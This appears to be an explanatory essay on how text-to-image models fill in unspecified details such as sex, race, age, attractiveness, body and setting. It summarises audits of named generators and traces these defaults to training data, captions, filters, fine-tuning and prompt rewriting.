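# Default aesthetics in image-generating AI: where they come from and who should set them

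## How an image model fills in what the prompt leaves out

A text-to-image model is a computer program that makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Well-known examples include Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Nano Banana. Most users write short prompts, but every part of a picture has to show something, so the model fills in many details the user didn't specify, such as faces, ages, bodies, clothes and rooms. When the same model is given the same prompt many times, it tends to produce the same kind of person in the same kind of light.

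The prompt "a photo of a nurse on a break" specifies a job, a situation and a medium. The picture also has to show a man or a woman with a particular age, face, build and skin tone. The nurse might wear scrubs or a cardigan, and sit in a staff room or stand by a back door, lit by a ceiling tube or a low sun. Unlike a novelist, a photographer can leave these details open only by hiding them.

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, sorted such gaps by where they come from. Some details go unmentioned because everybody assumes them. Caption writers don't mention, for example, that the people in a picture are wearing clothes. Some are objects that an action implies, like the knife in "a monkey cutting a cake". Others depend on the country, such as what counts as breakfast, or the currency and the side of the steering wheel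 in "a man counting money in a car". Others concern the camera's lens, depth of focus and angle, which also carry meaning. Film-makers, for instance, shoot from below to make a character look powerful. A prompt is *underspecified* if it leaves open an attribute that the picture must show. Practically every prompt is underspecified by this definition, though longer prompts are less so.

Several methods partly solve the problem. Hutchinson and colleagues discuss keeping pictures as vague as the prompt by using stick figures, blurred backgrounds or people with their backs turned. They thought it more workable to return a set of varied pictures, so that a request for "a boss" yields many different bosses. A system can also ask the user for details. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives a language model instructions that provide for clarifying questions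 before the image is generated. Once the questions stop, the model has to write a complete description, and where the user never specified something visually important it must "fill in the most likely choice". This rule can exaggerate a majority, because if six in ten nurses were women, always choosing the more likely sex would make every nurse in the pictures a woman.

Researchers in this area have not settled on a vocabulary. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) uses "attribute hallucination" for properties that a model adds without being asked, as when it draws "a doctor" as a man in a white coat or "a wedding cake" with tall white tiers. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) uses "default images" for a different phenomenon, in which Midjourney produces closely similar pictures from unrelated prompts. The more useful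 sense of *default* is statistical, and it follows from how these programs work.

### From noise to a picture

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related designs. To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to a picture and adjust a neural network until it can estimate the clean picture from the noisy one, with the caption as a hint. They do this with an enormous collection of pictures and at every level of noise, including levels that completely hide the original. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network's estimate to remove a little of it, and repeats.

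Holderrieth and Erives (2026), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes, build a flow model from one repeated step. With the prompt written in, it reads:

x(t + h) = x(t) + h · u(x(t), t, prompt)

Here x is the list of numbers that encodes the picture, h is the size of the step, and u is the direction of change that the network computes. At t = 0, x is random noise; at t = 1 it is the finished picture. The step itself contains no chance. The same starting noise with the same prompt gives the same picture, and fresh noise gives a different nurse. (Diffusion models can also inject new noise along the way.)

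Holderrieth and Erives treat generation as sampling because there is no single best picture of a dog, only a range of pictures that fit the prompt better or worse. They express how well a picture fits as a probability. Developers try to train a network whose outputs follow the distribution of pictures given the prompt. Each run is then one draw from that distribution, like one throw of a loaded die. Nobody knows the true distribution, so developers use a finite collection of examples in its place. What the model is likely to produce for the word "nurse" therefore depends on which pictures of nurses the collection holds.

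An image model settles some details earlier in the run than others. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, measured this on a model that generates tiny pictures in ten classes, including horses and trucks. Khilar paused the generation of 320 images at 12 noise levels, restarted each image 12 times from every pause, and counted how often each class resulted. If 11 of 12 restarts produce a horse, the image's class is nearly settled. The choice between vehicle and animal settled earlier in the run than the choice between one animal and another, when the noise level was about twice as high.

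Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, worked with a much larger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture using the generator's internal activity part-way through its 28 steps. Many of the questions were about details the prompt left out. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, one question was about the colour of the letter, which turned out to be dark green. After step 6, answers about layout, brightness and viewpoint improved little, while answers about clothing, hair and colour improved a good deal. A correct early answer shows that the information is already present in the half-finished image, but a wrong one is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the language model may have missed it.

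To find where in the network a model fills in details the prompt omits, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", labelled them, and looked for the layers whose activity best predicted the labels. Layers that relate parts of the picture to one another did better than layers that bring in the text. That makes sense, since the text doesn't specify those details. The person's sex, for instance, emerges from random noise and learned regularities together, without any step in which the program looks up what a person ought to look like.

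### What a default is

A *default* is the distribution of a visible attribute, such as age, across many images made from a prompt that does not mention it. A single image is one draw from that distribution, so it is weak evidence of the default. To estimate a default, a researcher generates a batch of images from the prompt, labels each one, and calculates the share that shows each value. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) did this in *GRADE* for 12 models and 720,000 images, and found some very lopsided defaults, such as cookies that are round 98% of the time. A default includes the less common values as well as the most common one, so a model that shows women in 60% of its nurse pictures has a very different default from one that shows them in all of its nurse pictures, even though the typical nurse is a woman in both.

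In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested six models that anyone can download, using five hospital jobs and five wordings (a plain portrait, a "corporate" one, a "beautiful" one and so on). They made 100 pictures for each combination and sorted them by eye into men and women. All 3,000 nurses were women, though for any one model and wording, 100 pictures without a man are still compatible with a true share of about 3% men.

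Portraits of surgeons varied more. Qwen-Image produced only men, while FLUX.1-dev averaged 23% men, and its share rose from 5% for a "beautiful" portrait to 67% for a "corporate" one. A default therefore depends on both the model and the wording of the prompt, so saying that FLUX "defaults to female surgeons" is incomplete without the prompt.

A model's many separate defaults reflect its *aesthetic prior*, a broader learned tendency towards certain looks, bodies, styles and settings before a user asks for any. We infer this prior from the defaults, which we can count.

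### What the model can do when asked

A model that never shows a male nurse by default may still produce one when asked. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures default behaviour and ability separately, with a "Does-it" and a "Can-it" metric. The Does-it prompts name a thing without describing it, as in "a table in a living room", and the Can-it prompts add an attribute, such as a material. All the models leaned towards wooden tables and passenger aeroplanes when the prompt didn't specify a kind, but some readily produced glass tables and military aircraft when it did.

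One large model produced birds with closed wings when the prompt didn't mention wings, but struggled to do so when the prompt asked for closed wings. A model with 8.1 billion parameters scored higher than one with 1.5 billion at following requests (0.374 against 0.299), but slightly lower on variety when the prompt left details unspecified (0.799 against 0.815). The difference in variety is small, and Teotia and colleagues' benchmark excludes people, so it is hard to know how far the trade-off extends to faces.

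Users notice a model's *override rate*, which is how often it delivers an explicitly requested attribute that differs from its default. Suppose two hypothetical models, A and B, each produce 95 women and 5 men in 100 pictures from the neutral prompt "a photo of a nurse on a break". When a user changes the prompt to "a photo of a male nurse on a break", model A returns a man 97 times in 100 and model B 50 times. The user of A usually only has to add one word, while the user of B must also make two attempts, on average, for each usable picture. An audit that used only the neutral prompt would miss this difference.

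In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped attributes, Qwen-Image looks much like model B. Given neutral prompts, it produced the stereotype in 52.5% of images and the opposite in 5.4%. When explicitly asked for the stereotype, it succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 48.1% when asked for the opposite.

Stronger defaults were no harder to override than weaker ones. Requests against the stereotype succeeded about 53% of the time in both cases, but only about 38% of the time where the stereotype never appeared unasked, perhaps because the model renders many of the attributes in that group badly in any case. The strength of the default did affect what the failed images showed. The stereotype appeared in 31.0% of the images that should have shown the opposite when every neutral image had shown it, compared with 2.8% when none had. In the latter group, most failures showed neither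 attribute.

### Compared with what?

Whether a default is too high or too low depends on the *reference distribution*, the distribution it is compared with, and no formula can determine which reference to use. Zaleska and colleagues score the mismatch as the straight-line distance between the two sets of shares. For the invented nurses, 95% women and 5% men, the distance from equal shares is √(0.45² + 0.45²), or about 0.64. If the reference were instead a workforce of 90% women, the distance for the same pictures would be about 0.07.

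Attractiveness is one trait that image models fill in. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned it. On one automated measure, the generated faces fell between ordinary people and professional fashion models, scoring 1.23 standard deviations above photographs of the former and 0.85 below the latter.

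When a prompt names a specific group, the generated images can sometimes be checked against that group's real demographics. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* compares 9,060 generated images of people with 29 diseases against the real epidemiology and finds too many White and normal-weight patients. A prompt for "a person" with no further context gives no specific population to compare against. OpenAI conceded in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which documents an image generator inside ChatGPT, that its chosen default might not match the population of any specific culture or region.

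### The production line

Several stages of development can influence a model's default aesthetic. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe in detail how one recent model was developed. They have a stake in the subject because they present their model as an answer to systems that have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics.

Training an image model begins with a huge stock of images, typically from the web, and text that describes them. At Krea, one model writes a long caption for each image and another rewrites it at different lengths. If most of the images captioned "nurse" show young women, a prompt for a nurse that doesn't specify age or gender will likely produce a young woman. Teotia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the balance of attributes in one model's training images and the balance in its output.

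Filters then discard duplicates, broken files and images with low scores. These scores often come from an *aesthetic predictor*, a model that rates how pleasing an image is without seeing a prompt. If the predictor gives dim, cluttered snapshots low scores, the filter will leave fewer photos of real staff rooms in the training data.

In *pretraining*, the longest stage, the network learns from the whole remaining collection and becomes likely to reproduce common combinations of job, face and setting. *Supervised fine-tuning* is further training on a small set of hand-picked images. Krea's team picked highly aesthetic ones and said it did so to bias the model in that direction, so the taste of a few people can affect every picture the model later makes. *Preference tuning* trains the generator to produce images that people choose or that score highly with a *reward model*, which predicts which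 image people would prefer for a given prompt. If raters lean towards smooth young faces, the generator will give more nurses such faces, even if no rater was thinking about nurses.

The product fills in the remaining details each time someone uses it. In *prompt rewriting*, a language model expands or alters the request before the image model receives it. One expansion in *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) turns "a cab driver" into a man with a weathered face and a worn leather jacket in a sunlit vintage taxi, which sets the driver's sex, rough age and clothes before image generation begins. Rewriting can also counteract a default. When the people in early testers' images were mostly white, young and female, OpenAI tuned ChatGPT's rewriting to specify more diverse people.

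*Sampling* is the process that turns noise into a picture. Its settings control the number of steps, the amount of fresh noise and the level of guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. Changing these settings can shift the proportions in the output even if the network stays the same. Khilar found that a coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled the imbalance between classes.

Counting nurses in a commercial app's images therefore measures the combined effect of all these stages. Vandewiele and colleagues used only downloadable models, partly because commercial services conceal their prompt rewriting and can change it without notice. Their 3,000 women came from models without hidden rewriting, so the explanation for them must lie in the data, the training or the sampling.

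## What the pictures show when looks, age, body and setting are not specified

In its October 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, OpenAI reported that the people in the model's pictures disproportionately looked White, female and young, much as they had with DALL·E 2, and that its scenes leaned towards a Western point of view. The people also tended to "match stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty". These findings came from the company's own analysis and early testing, and led to the change in ChatGPT's prompt rewriting.

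Audits from 2025 and 2026 find that most newer models still show young, light-skinned, good-looking people by default. The default person's sex has changed more, and now ranges from nearly always female to nearly always male, depending on the model and sometimes on a single word in the prompt.

### Sex, race and skin tone

In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (better known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four minimal prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri made 400 images per prompt with each model, 3,200 in all, and used face-analysis software to estimate each person's sex, race and age.

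Google's model produced women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's produced men 71% of the time. OpenAI's default therefore seems to have reversed since DALL·E 3, though the result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT Image 1.5 returned men for 99% of the "human being" prompts and 64% of the "person" prompts, but women for 72.5% of the "someone" prompts. Few users would expect the choice between these phrases to change the person's sex. Google's model returned mostly women for all four wordings.

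Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, found a similar spread among eight downloadable models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Using a neutral prompt for a photorealistic, front-facing portrait of a person, they collected 1,000 faces from each model and classified them with software. Women made up 3% of the faces from Proteus, 13% from Qwen-Image (which the team ran with an add-on for facial detail), 46% from Kolors and 95% from SANA. When the team gave Kolors an equally gender-neutral prompt in Chinese, the share of women fell from 46% to 0.3%.

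The two commercial models differed much less on race. Balestri's software classified 96% of the people as white. It classified none of the 1,600 people from Google's model as Black or Asian, and of the 1,600 from OpenAI's, it classified 38 as Black and 6 as Asian.

Defaults for race and skin tone are related but can differ. Balestri also measured facial skin colour, corrected for lighting, and sorted it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to divide skin into six types from palest to darkest. Nearly 90% of the GPT Image 1.5 faces fell into the two palest types. Google's model produced more medium tones, so presumably many of the people it generated look like white women with a tan. Make-up may account for some of those medium tones, because Balestri noticed that the women often wore blush, which the software can misclassify as darker skin.

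The open models varied more. White faces made up over 80% of the output of Proteus, SANA and Kolors, though Wei and colleagues estimate that White people are about 11% of the world's population. About 90% of the faces from Hunyuan-DiT were Asian. Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 each produced about 20% Black faces, slightly more than the world share of 17%. The differences between individual models were far larger than the difference between the Western and Chinese groups. When prompts were in Chinese, the share of White faces rose in three of the Chinese models: Hunyuan-DiT, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1.

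Counting one attribute at a time can hide how rarely some groups appear. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produced 17.2% women and 13.9% Black people, and nearly everyone it produced was under 40. If these attributes were independent, about 2.3% of its faces would have been young Black women. The actual share was 0.6%, or 6 faces in 1,000. The average across all eight models was 1.3%. Wei and colleagues estimated that young Black women make up 5.3% of the world's population by multiplying the population shares for age, race and gender.

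### Age

Most of these default people are young adults. Balestri's software estimated an average age of 26.5 for people in images from Google's model and 31.7 for those from OpenAI's. Neither model produced many children or old people. In six of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39. SANA's faces were even younger, with over 60% looking like white girls aged 10 to 19.

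Software classifies age less reliably than sex. On real photographs, the classifier that Wei and colleagues used chose the correct age band about 73% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly in neighbouring bands, however, so it is unlikely to have missed a large group of people over 60. Of the eight combinations of age, sex and race that the models produced least often, seven were in that oldest band.

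Naming a job doesn't seem to add much variety. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, generated 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations with Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. Some prompts gave only the job, as in "a photo of a baker", and others added a place or an activity. GPT-5-mini, a language model that can also read images, labelled 30 attributes of each picture. Its labels matched those of three human annotators about 83% of the time on a sample of 1,200 images. Kolli and colleagues then scored how concentrated each attribute was:

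concentration = 1 − H / log k

Here k is the number of possible labels and H is the entropy of their shares. H is highest when all the labels are equally common, which gives a score of 0. The score is 1 when everyone has the same label. Age had the highest score of any attribute, 0.978 across all the occupations, which corresponds to roughly 99 people in 100 falling into one broad age band. The score doesn't identify the band, so it is direct evidence that the people are similar in age but only indirect evidence that they are young.

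*Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*, a study of Stable Diffusion, found mostly middle-aged adults in the images. Children and old people were largely missing, except in pictures of poverty. The prompts concerned social themes such as wealth, citizenship and crime, which may produce older-looking people than a request for a portrait does.

Research on how image models portray old age can't easily show how often older people appear when a prompt doesn't specify age, because it starts from pictures of older people. For *Recapitulation of Ageism in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images*, ten analysts scored pictures from 2022 and 2023 and left out any that showed younger people, so their results describe only what older people look like when they appear.

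### Attractiveness

The software that Wei and colleagues used rated only 3.4% of faces from the neutral prompt as low in attractiveness. Human ratings are better evidence of how attractive people find a face, and Alvero and colleagues collected them for many recent models. Most of their prompts named an ethnic or national group, a sex and a job, such as a Nigerian female lawyer, so looks were one of the few things left unspecified. From the resulting 51,300 faces, the team drew a sample of 760 and mixed them with 614 photographs of real people. They cropped each picture to an oval that hid the hair, clothes and background. Then 550 American adults rated the faces from 1 to 7, and each face received about 20 ratings.

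The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored higher, and the table shows how much higher for some well-known ones. The last column gives the average gap, in standard deviations, on three automated measures of attractiveness.

| Generator | Human ratings: points above photographs | Automated measures: gap from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | +2.06 | +1.15 |
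| GPT Image 2 | +1.81 | +0.65 |
| Midjourney v6 | +0.97 | +0.88 |
| Midjourney v7 | +1.57 | +0.77 |
| Midjourney v8 | +1.62 | +0.36 |
| FLUX.1 dev | +1.93 | +1.10 |
| Qwen-Image | +1.38 | +1.32 |
| Nano Banana Pro | +0.37 | −0.52 |
| Nano Banana 2 | +0.62 | −0.01 |

By the automated measures, OpenAI's and Midjourney's faces have become more ordinary with each release, but the human ratings don't show the same trend. OpenAI's human score fell by less than the uncertainty in the ratings, and Midjourney's rose by more than half a point between versions 6 and 8. The human ratings deserve more weight because the automated measures were trained on photographs of real people and agree only moderately with human judgement (correlations of 0.48 to 0.61). However, the human ratings cover just 20 to 59 pictures per generator and reflect American taste.

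Google's two models produce the faces closest to ordinary ones, though these are still a third to two-thirds of a point more attractive than the faces in the photographs. OpenAI's faces are about two points more attractive. Generators therefore commonly make faces attractive by default, but how attractive varies a lot, even among leading commercial products. The audit covers 27 generators, but not ByteDance's Seedream.

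Image models also make some groups better-looking than others. Faces from prompts for Nigerian people scored lowest on all three automated measures, and faces from prompts for Black and Ethiopian people scored next lowest. The measures might favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to real photographs. On the main measure, which runs from 1 to 5, White people outscored Black people by 0.23 points in photographs and by 0.61 points in generated images. A constant bias in the measure cannot explain the extra difference.

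On the automated measures, the newer FLUX.2 produces faces that are closer overall to real photographs than those of FLUX.1 dev, but its gap between White and Black faces is about twice as large (1.09 points against 0.50).

### Body type and disability

Researchers at the University of Toronto asked Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion for images of male and female bodies, including athletes. They coded 300 images, according to lead author Delaney Thibodeau in the university's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*. The women were more often blond, young and in revealing clothes such as swimsuits, while the men were more often shirtless, hairy and extremely muscular. When the prompt asked for an athlete without giving a sex, 90% of the images showed a man. Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026), in *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*,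 call the resulting body standards exaggerated and probably impossible.

A conference abstract, *The 'Ideal' Body According to AI*, appears to report an earlier stage of the project, with only 48 images from the same three platforms. All the athletes and 95.6% of the non-athletes had low or very low body fat. High muscularity was much more common among athletes (22 of 24) than non-athletes (9 of 24). The leanness of the non-athletes is more informative, because asking for an athlete largely implies a lean body, but 24 images are too few for a precise estimate.

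The same problem affects findings about particular jobs. Kolli and colleagues found that all four models they tested drew dancers as slim, and athletes as athletic, in at least 95% of images. They note that such uniformity may reflect what people in an occupation really look like. Medical pictures allow a firmer comparison. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* reports an excess of normal-weight patients in pictures from Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney, as judged by twelve independent raters. The prompts named a disease, which if anything should have made the models less likely to default to healthy-looking people.

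Visible disability is almost absent. The University of Toronto team found none in its images, and neither did *Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI*. Some absence is expected because many disabilities don't show in a photograph, but wheelchairs, prosthetic limbs and white canes do. When a prompt mentions a disability, the model may use props to depict it. OpenAI noticed that DALL·E 3 had learned to strongly associate blindness or deafness with certain objects that might not be representative.

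### Sexualised images

Before DALL·E 3's release, OpenAI found that innocent prompts, such as one beginning "An individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park", occasionally produced suggestive pictures. This happened with both sexes but was more noticeable with women. OpenAI added a step that regenerates a picture when a detector flags it, steering the new one away from sexual content. At launch, the problem occurred 0.7% of the time on a set of prompts chosen to provoke it.

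Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, report a much higher figure, 22%, from a very different test. They wrote 1,496 prompts about a man, a woman or a non-binary person with some feature of appearance, such as "a woman with narrow lips". GPT-4 supplied the adjectives and sorted them into positive, negative and neutral. The researchers gave each prompt to two image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, the latter trained only on images marked as safe for work. Each model received the prompt once as written and once expanded by a language model, for a total of 5,984 images.

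Sixty women and non-binary people in the UK, all regular users of visual social media, rated 1,200 of the images, with three people rating each one. They classed the skin as one of the three lightest Fitzpatrick types in 86.5% of ratings and put the age between 18 and 34 in 74%. They also rated sexual content on a six-point scale from safe for work to not safe for work. The 22% that Dinkar and colleagues call explicit content is the share of ratings in the upper half of that scale, so it includes pictures that a rater found only somewhat sexualised. Another 56% of ratings were at the safest point.

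None of these percentages cleanly measures a default, because the prompts named beauty traits. A man described as having "grey hair" or "deep wrinkles" should look older than a man with no description, and specifying blue eyes makes light skin more likely. The study also fixed the shares of men, women and non-binary people at a third each. Every request was for a full-length photo, where revealing clothes are more likely to show than in a portrait. For the longer descriptions, the team also told the language models to avoid their usual safety refusals.

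Comparisons within the study are more useful. Traits that GPT-4 had labelled negative tended to produce more sexualised pictures, and women with neutral traits were rated the least sexualised. A plain request for a woman might score well below 22%. It might also produce lighter skin than the study's average, since women with neutral traits had some of the lightest skin. But even neutral traits were instructions, and the models didn't always follow them. Dinkar and colleagues thought all the women in the pictures for "a woman with narrow lips" had rather full ones.

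### Setting, light and apparent wealth

Defaults also affect the scene around the person. Kolli and colleagues found warm colouring in 95% to 100% of pictures of bakers, depending on the model, and in 90% to 98% of pictures of farmers. The mood was calm in 94% to 99% of pictures of chemists. An oven or a sunny field would explain some of the warm colouring. Some of the uniformity may also come from the test itself, because the team added the same request for a photographic style and a list of faults to avoid to its prompts.

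More surprisingly, putting people in places unrelated to their work made the scenes more alike across occupations. Compared with prompts that gave only the job, the concentration score rose by 0.18 for mood and 0.16 for weather. A prompt for a welder in a park specifies the place but not the weather or mood, and the models seem to fill these in much the same way for every occupation. The study covers attributes such as mood, colour and weather, but not the country, the kind of home or how expensive it looks.

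Prompts that name a nationality give some indirect evidence about whether the defaults are tied to particular places. In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) asked DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities, with one image per model for each combination. People wore traditional dress in 28.4% of the 2,060 images, sometimes when it was impractical for the activity. Five pictures per nationality from each model are too few to establish a default for any one country. The results do suggest that the models often treat a nationality as a request for traditional dress, which may mean that the clothes they show by default are also tied to particular places.

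*Intersectional analysis of visual generative AI* found that when a prompt named an ethnicity, Stable Diffusion sometimes changed only the skin tone and left the cultural setting as it was. A user who wants a family at dinner in Lagos may therefore have to describe the room as well as the family. The study also found that prompts about wealth or citizenship tended to produce white people, while prompts about crime tended to produce people with darker skin.

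It is harder to establish how well off the default person looks. Dinkar and colleagues' raters placed 69% of the people in the middle or lower-middle class, and women with neutral traits looked richer than men. But the raters agreed far less about class than about age or skin tone, probably because clothes and a partial background are poor evidence of income.

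## What training images and captions contribute

Some of these defaults could arise before anyone scores an image for beauty. An image model learns from pictures people chose to take and post, paired with text they wrote for their own purposes. Developers then remove some pictures and train longer on others. Any of these steps can change who appears when the prompt is only "a person".

### Who is in the pictures

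The training set that researchers know best is LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to images with accompanying texts, which a German non-profit released in 2022. Stable Diffusion was trained on it, and Midjourney was partly trained on it, according to *Models All The Way Down* by Buschek and Thorp, which also traces where the image-text pairs came from. LAION's software searched an archive of web pages for images with alt text, the description a site can attach for blind visitors and that search engines also read. Pinterest supplied about one pair in forty, and online shops hosted by Shopify supplied almost as many. Shop owners often write alt text to rank well in searches, so the text for one picture is the name of a pair of heart-shaped sunglasses and the brand that sells them.

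LAION then kept only pairs that scored well on CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how closely a text matches an image. Raising the cut-off by 0.01 would have removed 937 million pairs. The selection favours pictures with literal captions, many of which come from shops and pinboards. These pictures probably show more professional models than ordinary customers, but that is a guess that needs checking against the images.

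*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) used two programs, FairFace and DeepFace, to estimate the age, sex and race of people in a sample of the dataset's images. Of about a million links tried, just under half still worked, and these yielded 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. Both programs found that adults aged 20 to 39, White people (50% to 60% of faces) and men (57% to 61% by FairFace, over 70% by DeepFace) were overrepresented relative to equal shares for each group. White people would be heavily overrepresented relative to a census too. The age estimates are the least reliable, because FairFace picks the right age band only about 60% of the time and the two programs differ on whether people in their twenties or thirties are the most common.

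They agree on something more useful, which is that the balance of the sexes changes with age. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues measured this with a score called Ducher's Z. Where two groups overlap more than chance would predict, it is:

Z = (actual overlap − overlap expected by chance) / (largest possible overlap − overlap expected by chance)

FairFace's labels give Z = 0.35 for women and people aged 20 to 29. If women are 39% to 43% of all faces and outnumber people in their twenties, then women make up roughly 60% to 63% of the faces in their twenties. So women can be the majority of young adults even in a collection where most faces are male. Men are overrepresented above age 30 by FairFace's estimates and above 40 by DeepFace's, so middle-aged and older women are scarce.

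Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the nearly 200 million people their software could find in an earlier, smaller LAION collection. Men made up 42% and women 35%, with the rest unclear or mixed. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, but the software failed to assign a race to more than half of the people. Men outnumber women by less when researchers count whole figures as well as faces.

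### What captions leave out

The model learns from captions which words to attach to these pictures. People writing captions leave out what their readers can assume. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) trace this habit to the ordinary rules of conversation, under which speakers give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Somebody posting a photo from a stadium writes "at the game today!" and doesn't say how many people are in it. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of LAION's captions describe where one thing is in relation to another. Collecting more captions doesn't fix this, because people leave out the same things.

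Kamath and colleagues studied position, time, counting and negation. In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) studied race in COCO, a widely used set of photographs captioned by paid annotators. They estimated that annotators mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who looked Black and 0.03% of those who looked white, an 18-fold difference. About a quarter of the captions that called somebody white also mentioned a person of another race, as if annotators saw a need to mention whiteness only for contrast.

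Captions also tend to state a person's sex when it is unusual for the job. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that LAION's captions state the sex of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures of mechanics, 80 of men and 20 of women, setting aside the captions that mention sex at those rates would leave 56 men and about 6 women. Women would be 20% of the mechanics but only about 10% of those captioned simply "mechanic", the word a user with a short prompt will type.

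This lopsided labelling may also affect how a model interprets prompts. CLIP, which was used to filter LAION, also turns prompts into numbers in the early Stable Diffusion models. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) compared how well CLIP matched photographs of faces with "a photo of a person" and with wording that named the person's race. For white faces, the plain wording matched better 51%, 54% and 33% of the time in three sets of photographs. In two of those sets, it did so much less often for the other groups. So CLIP associates "person" more strongly with white faces than with Black or Asian ones, though far from exclusively. Balestri connects such defaults to older research on language, in which masculine forms made listeners think of men even after they had been told to interpret the words neutrally.

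It is less clear whether captions treat age the same way. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) found that CLIP matched captions to pictures of children and older people better than to pictures of young and middle-aged adults, by up to 18 percentage points, although those adults were far more common. One explanation is that people write "baby" or "elderly" in captions but rarely "thirty-year-old". If so, they would use "person" mostly for young and middle-aged adults.

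Many developers now have a model write the captions, as Krea does. Long machine-written captions could fix much of the problem by mentioning age and sex every time, but they don't do so automatically. Kamath and colleagues found the same omissions of position and number in captions that a language model wrote. For the same COCO photographs, more demanding instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of these details. Krea also uses shortened captions, which must again leave something out.

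### What safety filters remove

Before training DALL·E 2, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures. It set them to catch practically everything objectionable, even if that meant many false alarms, and they removed about 5% of the collection, most of it harmless. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compares two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, that were identical except that one was trained on filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced more images of men than women, while the filtered copy produced almost only men.

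OpenAI suggested two causes. The original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been quicker to flag women. Word counts from the captions confirmed the direction of the effect. The filters made "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined mentions. That shift is too small to explain a nearly all-male set of chief executives. Perhaps the filter removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model exaggerated the change. OpenAI gave no count for the "a ceo" pictures.

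It compensated by giving more weight to the remaining pictures of the kinds the filter had removed most. Another classifier estimated the probability p that a picture came from the unfiltered collection, and the picture's weight in training was p / (1 − p). A picture with p = 0.8 had a weight of 4. With these weights, the change in frequency for both words shrank to about 1%.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. This enlarged the training set and, according to the company, reduced the model's bias against generating women. The looser filters may also have let in more mildly sexualised pictures of women, like those an early version of the model sometimes produced without being asked. If so, a developer who relies on a broad filter has to choose between too few women and too many women in suggestive poses, which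 is a good reason to prefer narrower filters and reweighting.

### Small sets of hand-picked pictures

Supervised fine-tuning uses far fewer pictures. Meta's 2023 generator, Emu, made the method well known. Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) describe in *Emu* how they began with billions of images. Automatic filters, including an aesthetic score, reduced these to a few hundred million, and further signals, such as the number of likes, reduced them to 200,000. Trained annotators cut that to 20,000. Specialists who knew the principles of photography then chose the final 2,000.

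The specialists' guidelines called for balanced composition, angled light, vibrant colours and an uncluttered background. Annotators also judged whether each photo was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. None of these rules concerns a person's age, build or face, but the guidelines listed a less flattering angle as a fault, and likes on a social network may well go to good-looking people. Dai and colleagues called their criterion "subjective and culturally dependent".

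Fine-tuning on two thousand pictures can change a model already trained on 1.1 billion because each picture is repeated many times. Training ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 pictures each, enough to use every chosen picture up to 480 times. People comparing the tuned and untuned models preferred the look of the tuned one 82.9% of the time on one set of prompts and 91.2% on another. Dai and colleagues think that the untuned model could already make beautiful pictures and that tuning restricts it to making them consistently. If so, fine-tuning changes a default without necessarily removing the ability to produce anything else. The comparisons didn't measure who was in the pictures, so the effect on faces and bodies is an inference.

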